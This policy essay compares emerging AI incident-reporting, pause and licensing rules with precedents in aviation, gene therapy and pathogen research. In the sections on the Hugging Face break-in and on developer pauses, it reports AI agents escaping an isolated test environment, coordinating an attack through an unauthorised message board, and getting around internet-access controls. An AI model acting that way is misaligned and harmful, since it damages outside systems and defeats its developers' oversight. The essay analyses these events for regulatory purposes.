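Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a rare liver disorder that prevents the body from clearing ammonia properly. He had a mild form and controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that tested the safety of a treatment intended for babies with the fatal form. Doctors infused a weakened adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, to carry a working gene into his liver. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later, on 17 September.

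The FDA found that earlier volunteers in the trial had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have stopped and consulted the agency. The researchers had also given Gelsinger the infusion even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of similar viruses. The university and a hospital involved in the trial later settled government claims for about $1 million in total, without admitting wrongdoing.

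NIH then asked researchers who had used adenoviruses in other trials to report all serious adverse events (deaths, life-threatening reactions and other grave medical problems). It received 691 reports. Researchers had submitted only 39 of them (less than 6 per cent) promptly, as the NIH Guidelines required. Many of the patients were already very ill, so the treatment may not have caused all of the other 652 events, but the purpose of collecting the reports was to determine which ones it had caused.

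NIH's written rules clearly required researchers to report any serious event immediately, whether or not they thought the treatment was responsible. Researchers or their sponsors also had to report to the FDA, but its rules for rapid reporting covered only events that were both unexpected and associated with the treatment. A researcher who had met the FDA's requirements could easily think that no further report was needed. In 1997, NIH had ended its advisory committee's role in approving individual trials, and some researchers wrongly assumed that the duty to report to NIH had ended too.

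The FDA kept most reports confidential because they might contain trade secrets, while NIH discussed safety problems publicly. Companies feared that a public report of a death would help competitors or frighten investors and volunteers, and some asked NIH to keep their reports secret. Reporting late to NIH carried little risk. NIH could withdraw funding, but it was unlikely to notice a late report because it had not been checking which ones were missing.

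In 2001 NIH brought its reporting rules into line with the FDA's. Researchers then had to report serious events that were unexpected and possibly connected with the treatment within 15 days, or within seven if the event was fatal or life-threatening. This removed the conflicting definitions but gave researchers more discretion to decide that the treatment was not responsible. The agencies later built a shared database. NIH ended its separate reporting requirement in 2019, leaving the FDA to collect the reports.

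Pilots who report a mistake receive immunity that reduces their risk of punishment. Gene therapy researchers had no equivalent, and reporting a patient's death risked delaying the trial and attracting bad publicity. It is hard to make a reporting duty work when staying silent is less risky and nobody is checking.

### What AI developers must report

California was the first American state to require reports from frontier AI developers. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

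The definition covers four kinds of incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The third is loss of control over a model, resulting in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except during a test designed to provoke such deception.

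Three of the four parts require actual harm, so a developer that regained control of a model just before it hurt someone might not have to report it. But in aviation, a manufacturer must report the loss of two hydraulic systems even if the pilots land safely.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines an incident much as California does but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred. The shorter deadline is therefore useful only if the developer recognises an incident quickly. Reports will go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

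The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines these as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code of practice adds deadlines that start when a developer learns that its model was involved. The first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

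Under the laws of both American states and the EU, these reports go mainly to governments. California exempts them from its public records law, though its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage candour, as it does in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but that system also has a database that lets other pilots learn from each report. An annual summary would probably come too late for rival developers whose systems had the same fault. California also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who warn of certain catastrophic dangers. This protects employees who report the company but does little for an engineer who wants to admit his own mistake.

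### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was a real test case for these duties. Between 11 and 13 July, an automated attacker used a malicious dataset to run its own code on the company's systems, gained wider privileges and moved through the internal network.

Hugging Face caught the attack, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it published an account that blamed an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Record reports in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own five days later. The victim, rather than the developer that had lost control of the agents, therefore discovered the break-in and first told the public about it.

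OpenAI had been testing several models on cybersecurity tasks with reduced safeguards. The models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable OpenAI model, was also involved.

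It is unclear which laws required a report. Nobody was injured, so any duty to report in California probably depended on the law's provision on deception. The agents had communicated through unauthorised channels and bypassed controls during a test, but OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the agents' behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. If California's law applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report, 15 days after it traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. New York's law was not yet in force.

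OpenAI had signed the EU's code, which would have required a report on a serious cyber breach by 25 July. But OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible, and it is unsettled whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. The Commission also had no power to issue fines until August. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly before any of these deadlines, but only after Hugging Face had started looking for the attacker.

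The earlier warnings are more troubling. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. If OpenAI had been obliged to report these near misses to an outside body, someone might have asked why agents kept escaping. But reporting might not have been enough, since the FAA had plenty of reports in the Potomac case and still did not act.

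OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the incident. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working for METR spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack and coordinated it on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The investigators said that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed no information that was important to their conclusions.

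That statement is valuable, and the review was much better than none. But OpenAI chose the investigators and limited their review to 7–13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They could not independently examine what staff had known in May and June, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own report for that period. The NTSB would not accept such a limit from an airline. In comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for the terms and suggested that the law should compel access once an incident passes a set level of severity.

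According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that investigators in a full inquiry should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough inquiries, someone would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR also suggests a narrower first investigation to establish the basic facts quickly, much as the NTSB publishes preliminary findings and urgent recommendations while its main inquiry continues.

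A standing investigator with the NTSB's powers could have compelled much of this. It could have ordered OpenAI to preserve the message board, the logs and the exact model versions before anyone changed them, subpoenaed the warnings from May, and questioned their recipients under oath. It could also have examined Hugging Face's defences and published its conclusions without either company's permission. The police can compel evidence too, but they are looking for a crime, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A safety investigator would still investigate why the test environment failed, even if no one had committed a crime.

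Running the models would be harder than examining a wreck, because the investigator would need scarce computing power and a secure place to run an unreleased model that had just escaped from another secure environment. A new government agency might struggle to match METR's small team, which had useful experience and reported five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. A public investigator could employ teams like METR's while keeping the subpoena power and control over the investigation's scope.

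Such a body could recommend that every developer check its test environments for the same weakness, but no American agency has a general power to make AI developers comply. In aviation, the FAA can make a safety recommendation mandatory by issuing an airworthiness directive.

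## Approving, pausing and withdrawing products

Most airworthiness directives let an aircraft keep flying once its owner has made a repair. But sometimes a regulator has to keep a product out of use altogether. It can require an official's approval before anyone may sell the product, order a pause while people find out whether something is wrong, or withdraw a product that customers already use.

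The burden of proof differs for approving, withdrawing and pausing a product. A developer seeking approval has to produce the evidence, and delay mostly hurts the developer. A regulator that wants to withdraw an approved product usually has to justify taking away a right it granted. Regulators can often order a pause on suspicion alone, which is tolerable mainly because the pause is meant to be temporary.

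### From application to type certificate

An aircraft manufacturer starts by sending the FAA an application with drawings and basic data. The design must generally meet the rules in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer of an airliner then has five years to finish, after which it must accept more recent rules. The FAA can therefore change its requirements for future designs without changing them for a company that is partway through the process.

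The two sides next agree on the certification basis, a list of every regulation that applies to the design, plus any special conditions. The manufacturer sets out in its certification plans how it will show compliance with each item. It may fly prototypes under experimental certificates, but not with paying passengers. Once the company's results are good enough, the FAA authorises official test flights with FAA pilots. Daniel Elwell told the Senate in March 2019 that this process took five years for the 737 MAX and included 297 certification flights.

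The FAA decides whether to certify a design, although the manufacturer produces nearly all the evidence. Under the statute, the agency "shall" certify a design that meets the standards, so a company that satisfies the published rules is entitled to approval. An official who is uneasy about a design has to identify a rule it breaks or persuade the agency to write a special condition. The factory and each finished aircraft need separate approvals.

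A type certificate has no expiry date. Before suspending or revoking one, the FAA must normally give its reasons and hear the holder's reply. The holder can appeal to the NTSB. In an emergency the suspension takes effect immediately, but the NTSB must decide the appeal within 60 days.

The FAA very rarely suspends an airliner's type certificate. The best-known case is the DC-10. In May 1979 an engine tore away from one as it took off from Chicago, and 273 people died. The FAA suspended the type certificate on 6 June and restored it 37 days later. By then, investigators had found that maintenance crews had cracked the engine mounting by using a forklift to remove the engine and its support in one piece. Airlines could inspect for that damage and stop using the method.

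### Grounding the 737 MAX

On 12 March 2019, two days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the MAX, though China and the European Union had already done so. The next day, more precise satellite tracking data and newly reported physical evidence from the crash site suggested that the flight had resembled Lion Air's. The FAA then issued an emergency order that grounded the aircraft but left its type certificate in force.

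The FAA grounded the aircraft before anyone had established the cause of the second crash, because that crash resembled the first. Airlines could put passengers on other aircraft, while a third crash could have killed another 150 people or more. The resemblance would have been far too weak as evidence to justify revoking the certificate permanently.

The order did not specify which repairs would end the grounding or when it would end. But the FAA already had certification rules for judging repairs, and it added conditions as the work went on. In June 2019 its pilots found in a simulator that a fault in a flight computer's microprocessor, which had played no part in either crash, could also move the tail without a command. Boeing kept predicting a return to service within months, and in December the FAA told Boeing's chief executive that the schedule was unrealistic.

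In August 2020 the agency published its conditions as a draft airworthiness directive, and about 230 people and organisations commented during the 45-day public comment period. Under the final version, issued on 18 November, MCAS had to compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shut itself off if they disagreed by more than a set amount. It could act only once each time the angle became too high, and pilots had to be able to overcome it with the control column. Airlines also had to install a working alert for disagreement between the sensors, separate some wiring, adopt new emergency procedures, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. The FAA separately required simulator training for pilots, which Boeing had tried hard to avoid.

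The grounding had lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion. Ending it was relatively uncontroversial among regulators because a mechanic or inspector could check nearly every condition on each aircraft. Other authorities made their own decisions. The European Union cleared the MAX in January 2021 with some extra conditions, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

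A regulator can also end a pause before anyone has explained the failure. The FAA let the 787 fly again in April 2013, after Boeing insulated the battery cells, enclosed the battery in steel and added a pipe to vent smoke outside the aircraft. The NTSB did not finish its investigation until late 2014. The FAA could reasonably accept the new design because it was meant to contain a battery fire whatever its cause.

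### Pausing pathogen research

American officials had no comparable rules when they paused research that might make pathogens more dangerous. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said the work would help scientists recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but critics feared a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. A government advisory board first wanted the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind. Both papers appeared in 2012, after which nobody could have withdrawn the information.

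The researchers themselves announced a 60-day halt in January 2012, but it lasted a year. They ended it after saying that they had explained the benefits of the work and that governments had had time to review their policies.

The federal government imposed its own pause on 17 October 2014. That summer, dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had possibly been exposed to live anthrax, and a scientist had found forgotten vials of smallpox at NIH. The pause stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The government also asked researchers to suspend similar work already under way. Scientists call such experiments gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless biology.

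The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. An advisory board commissioned a long study of risks and benefits and made recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. The health department turned it into a review framework that December, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, after more than three years.

Meanwhile, NIH's important decisions were about what the pause covered. It had stopped about 20 projects but later exempted roughly half. Some of the exempted scientists were adapting the MERS virus to mice to test treatments during an outbreak. In 2016 NIH also decided that the pause did not apply to planned coronavirus experiments by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. But it required EcoHealth to stop and report if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent.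 NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly when mice infected with one such virus became sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this. NIH also said that the viruses in those experiments were genetically too distant to have become the virus that causes Covid-19.

The 2017 framework replaced the pause with case-by-case approval. If a project was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, the funding agency had to send the proposal to a review group in the health department. The group advised on the risks, the benefits and whether a safer method existed, and the agency then decided whether to fund the project. The group reviewed only three projects in the framework's first few years, perhaps because few scientists proposed such work or because agencies rarely referred it. In January 2023 GAO criticised the department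 for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

The White House science office tried to fix this with a May 2024 policy. Researchers would have to identify risky proposals, their institutions would review them, and the most dangerous work would also need department-level review. The policy covered more pathogens than the earlier rules, and institutions had a year to prepare.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The same order reopened the rules on DNA screening and cut off funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. It also suspended federal funding for such research in the United States, at least until the new policy was ready. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years.

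NIH then had to apply a broad definition without the policy meant to make it usable. It asked grant holders to identify affected projects by the end of June. By July it had flagged about 40, including some studies of tuberculosis, according to press reports. The new policy was due at the beginning of September 2025, but the science office had still not issued it at the start of 2026. Under the order, the suspension continues until the office does so.

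Officials set a process for ending the 2014 pause but no date, and nothing happened when they missed the date set for the 2025 suspension. Scientists could not end either pause by making an experiment safer, because they were waiting for a policy that only the government could write. Boeing at least knew that a better repair would bring the MAX closer to flying. When researchers have no way to help end a pause, they have to seek exemptions, argue that their work falls outside the definition, or move to another subject. Officials also have less reason to hurry, because the delay does not hurt them and any accident after they lift the pause will look like their fault.

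An open-ended pause can still be the right choice. If an experiment has a small chance of starting a pandemic, avoiding that risk may justify losing three years of research. But the officials who ordered the pause never said how low the risk had to be before work could restart, so it was hard to judge whether three years was too long or too short.

### A voluntary review and a private letter

The US government also had no published standard for releasing AI models when it began intervening in their release in June 2026. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June described the new system as voluntary. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They also had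 to set the threshold at which a model would become a "covered frontier model". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) adds that agencies had until 1 August to design a framework for developers to consult the government before release.

Under Trump's AI cybersecurity order, a developer could give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order voluntary only "in form", because it set up classified NSA benchmarks and a government-managed review period.

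The government stopped a model ten days later, well before the framework was due. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, the first public version of its most capable class of models. Fable was supposed to pass certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Anthropic had kept a similar model, Mythos 5, from wide release because of its hacking ability. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain an export licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Chatbot companies rarely know their users' citizenship, so continuing to serve only Americans would have been very hard. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

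Lutnick sent the order as a private letter. Anthropic said the order rested on a misunderstanding about a possible jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Its executives negotiated with Lutnick and the White House, and the government eased some of the limits on Mythos on 26 June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company succeeded by reassuring officials that it could make the safeguards harder to evade. Anthropic also promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for later models. The public could use Fable again from 1 July, but only a vetted group of American organisations regained access to Mythos.

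The suspension was short, and officials had serious cause for concern. A model that can find and exploit software flaws may do great damage if anyone can unlock it, and the Hugging Face attack followed within a month. Export controls worked quickly because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. The controls could not have recalled a model such as Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December for anyone to download (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Of the three powers, only approval before release works reliably for open models.

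The way the government ended the suspension is much harder to defend. Zafar (2026) points out in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department never publicly explained its controls. At the time, Anthropic was suing the Defense Department for labelling it a risk to the military's supply chain. Without published reasons, outsiders could not tell how much of the decision was about the jailbreak and how much was about that dispute. Other developers could not learn what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government, so they did not know what to do with their own models. Ghaffary and Eastland add that lawyers questioned whether export controls could regulate access to an AI model at all.

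On 26 June Sam Altman said that, at the government's request, OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 Sol first to selected partners approved by the administration and more widely later. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen its rival's main product become unavailable overnight. Because the government had made a request rather than issued an order, OpenAI also had nothing to appeal, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can challenge a suspension before the NTSB.

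In late June, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay by a former White House staffer, gave the fullest version of the industry's complaint. It argued that the 2 June order had in practice created a licensing system and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's small AI testing unit, might have written a standard, but the essay said they had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. If the eventual standard was classified, developers might still not know what they had to show.

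The essay also gives two reasons why delay is so harmful to an AI developer. A company recovers a large share of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so a month's review takes up much of the model's most profitable period. Delay also holds back safeguards, which improve partly through use because large numbers of people find weaknesses and needless refusals that a small test group misses. The essay accepts that the administration's security concerns were legitimate, and it carries a disclaimer that its views are not OpenAI's.

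The author wrongly predicted that officials would refuse every request for general release until they had a standard, but they allowed Fable back within days. If anything, this strengthens the complaint about missing standards. The government could approve or refuse a release without one, so the outcome depended on what each company could negotiate, and a well-connected developer may do better in such talks than a careful one.

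The government could keep its individual tests secret and still publish the result a model must achieve. For example, a rule might require that a team of experts, given a set number of days, be unable to make the model carry out certain attacks.

### Pauses that developers choose

Developers also stopped their own work several times in 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. As it explained in *Path to Astra*, it had also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and within days said it would also pause other training, testing and use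 of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests in August and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend), according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Phillips adds Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors.

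In all these cases the company decided to pause, mostly on evidence only it had seen, and decided when to restart. That has advantages. OpenAI's engineers could stop a training run as soon as they noticed the problem, without a regulator having to prove anything. A company can also pause at a much earlier stage than the FAA usually does, since it controls the model before anyone outside knows it exists.

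A company that relies on its own confidence to decide when to restart can do so even if the evidence has barely changed. OpenAI published no test that its new safeguards had to pass. Anthropic's 14-day wait is easier for outsiders to understand, but it only guarantees a delay. The wait would be more useful if staff spent it looking for specific faults and had to extend it if they found one.

Competition probably limits how long these pauses last. In the same essay, Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use powerful new models to build better ones, at least four times as long as the period Anthropic has adopted for itself. The two positions can be consistent, because a legal delay would also apply to Anthropic's rivals. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that day that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before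 passing successive levels of capability, and that shared standards would protect more cautious companies from a competitive disadvantage.

Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think that slowing down is not enough. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Like the 2014 funding pause, this one would end when the government had finished a task of its own. Congress would control the timing, so a majority opposed to AI development could prolong the pause by not creating the agency.

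### Three bills in Congress

Three other bills would let a federal regulator stop a dangerous model under more specific conditions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, in the newsletter Transformer) compares them. All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and give the government power to block them. They would also let states keep their own stronger laws.

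| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan; Rep. Jay Obernolte co-led the July version | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July; Trahan has revised it | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Regulator | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, acting largely through CAISI |
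| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can refuse release or issue an emergency order |
| State law | July version limited it; revision keeps stronger laws | Keeps stronger laws | Keeps stronger laws |

The FRONTIER Act relies least on approval. As introduced on 23 July, it would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about its models and report incidents. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, those developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework, an annual independent audit and registration. The revenue threshold is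 a tenth of California's, so the bill could cover a well-funded laboratory that still has few customers.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that the new Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and license the private verifiers. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as having no binding federal safety standards. The two descriptions are compatible, because a rule can specify what a safety framework must contain without setting how safe the model has to be.

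Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring report. That test would be hard to meet. The FAA grounded the MAX after two similar crashes, before the cause was established, and Boeing could have argued that no particular flight was in imminent danger. If courts read "imminent" strictly, the Secretary might have to wait until a model was already causing harm.

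The same version would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would lift that bar for stronger state laws, but a week after publishing a summary on 19 November, she had not released the bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that she is still talking to Obernolte.

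The MONITOR Act comes closest to the type certificate because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would put the practice on a firmer legal basis than a request or a private letter. But type certification also works because published rules set out what a manufacturer must prove, and the FAA must approve a design that meets them. A licence without those two features would leave developers roughly where they were in June.

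The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors issued an outline on 19 November and a full draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the public, or even the companies' own staff, could use them. Models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also require a company to commit to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

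Requiring tests before internal use is an advantage over an ordinary licence. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had not been released, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have covered it. This was less of a problem for aviation regulators because a prototype aircraft usually endangers only its test crew and the people beneath it, while a prototype AI agent can reach computers anywhere if its isolation fails.

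The bills' timetables also differ. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set 180-day deadlines for its three main groups of rules. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The wait also means that, for up to 18 months, the Secretary could stop a model before the government had finished writing the standards its developer would have to meet to release it again. Congress could avoid this by requiring each emergency order to state its reasons, the evidence that would end it, and a date by which the government must renew it or let it lapse.

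Under a rival bill, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, MeriTalk reports. This protects companies from an endless review, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by default. If a missed deadline blocked release instead, the developer's competitors and critics would have a reason to keep the agency short of money. A better rule might require a named official to justify any extension publicly, and let the developer ask a court to enforce the deadline.

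Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act focuses on withdrawal. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside users and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The bill might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, though Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in that attack.

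None of these bills is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member voted, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. President Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, but Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor in its current form.

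## How long rules take to change and how often AI models do

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which is quick by the standards of aviation regulation. But if the most capable AI model keeps changing as often as it has since early 2024, about eleven models will take the lead in that time.

### Measured times for the four layers

GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) examined 76 significant rules that the FAA worked on between fiscal years 1995 and 2000. The agency finished 29 of them in that period, taking a median of about two and a half years from the formal start to the final rule. Six of the 29 took ten years or more.

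Those times leave out the wait before the FAA formally starts work on a rule. GAO looked at 20 rules that Congress had ordered and 12 that the NTSB had recommended. The FAA started about 60 per cent of the ordered rules within six months, but a quarter of the ordered rules and a third of the recommended ones waited at least five years.

Deciding on a single product can take even longer than making a typical rule. The FAA usually takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft and three to five to certify a changed one. For engineered crops, the agricultural economists Smart, Blum and Wesseler calculated average approval times in *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States and the European Union* (2017).

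| Layer | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | California's SB 53, from introduction to force | 12 months |
| Statute | US aircraft certification reform, from the second 737 MAX crash to enactment | 21 months |
| Statute | New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to force | 22 months |
| Statute | EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months |
| Statute | EU law on gene-edited plants, from proposal to application | 5 years |
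| Agency regulation | Significant FAA rules, from formal start to final rule | Median 2.5 years |
| Agency regulation | US rules for engineered plants, from the start of proposals to the 2020 rule | Nearly 15 years |
| Standard or guidance | First full revision of the NIH Guidelines | 2.5 years |
| Standard or guidance | Extending the NIH Guidelines to synthetic DNA, from proposal to effect | 4 years |
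| Standard or guidance | Replacing the previous version of the DO-178 software standard | 19 years |
| Single product | Special conditions for the 787's batteries, from draft to final | 5 months |
| Single product | Changed aircraft | 3–5 years |
| Single product | New aircraft type | 5–9 years |
| Single product | Engineered crop in the US, 1998–2015 | Average 6.8 years |
| Single product | Engineered crop in the EU, 1996–2015 | Average 4.8 years |

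The two crop figures do not show that Europe is faster. The American figure includes years of field trials, while the European figure starts with the risk assessment and mostly covers crops that Europe imports rather than grows.

Lower layers of rules are supposed to change faster, but the table only partly supports this. California passed a statute and put it into force within a year, while RTCA took 19 years to replace a software standard that no legislature had to approve. Simpler procedures allow faster change, but someone still has to want it. Boeing, for example, had an aircraft to certify when the FAA wrote the battery conditions. Legislators can also move quickly when a deadline is close, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in about eight months.

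In 1998 the FAA tried to speed up its rulemaking by setting targets of 450 days from the start of a project to a published proposal, and 310 days from the close of public comments to the final rule. In the three years before the reform, 47 per cent of its projects were fast enough to meet the first target, compared with only 19 per cent in the three years after. GAO found that the agency kept several layers of internal review, changed its priorities after accidents and often left hard policy questions until late. The FAA later carried out eight of GAO's ten recommendations and tied executives' bonuses to finishing important rules on time.

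It is hard to tell whether this helped. DOT OIG, the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that the average time to finish a significant rule across the whole department rose from 3.9 years in 1999 to 5.4 years in 2004. But the department also finished 39 per cent more rules in 2004, and clearing old projects from a backlog raises the average even if an agency is working faster.

Recent cases are just as mixed. In early 2022, the FAA began writing rules for powered-lift aircraft, which take off like helicopters and cruise like aeroplanes. It published them in late 2024, according to its testimony to a House committee. These rules are temporary, and the agency will use the data it gathers under them to write permanent ones. Congress also told the FAA to update its standards for electric engines by May 2027. The FAA planned to give that work to an advisory committee, but the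 committee lost its members in August 2025 when the Trump administration reorganised such bodies across the government. The aviation news service AIN (2026) reported in May 2026 that the work had stalled.

When general rules fall behind new designs, officials issue special conditions and exemptions for individual products. The FAA's *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization*, proposed in June 2026, would update the standards for airliners so that new designs need fewer of these, which the FAA expects to shorten certification. The FAA had promised the proposal for December 2025, according to Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process*.

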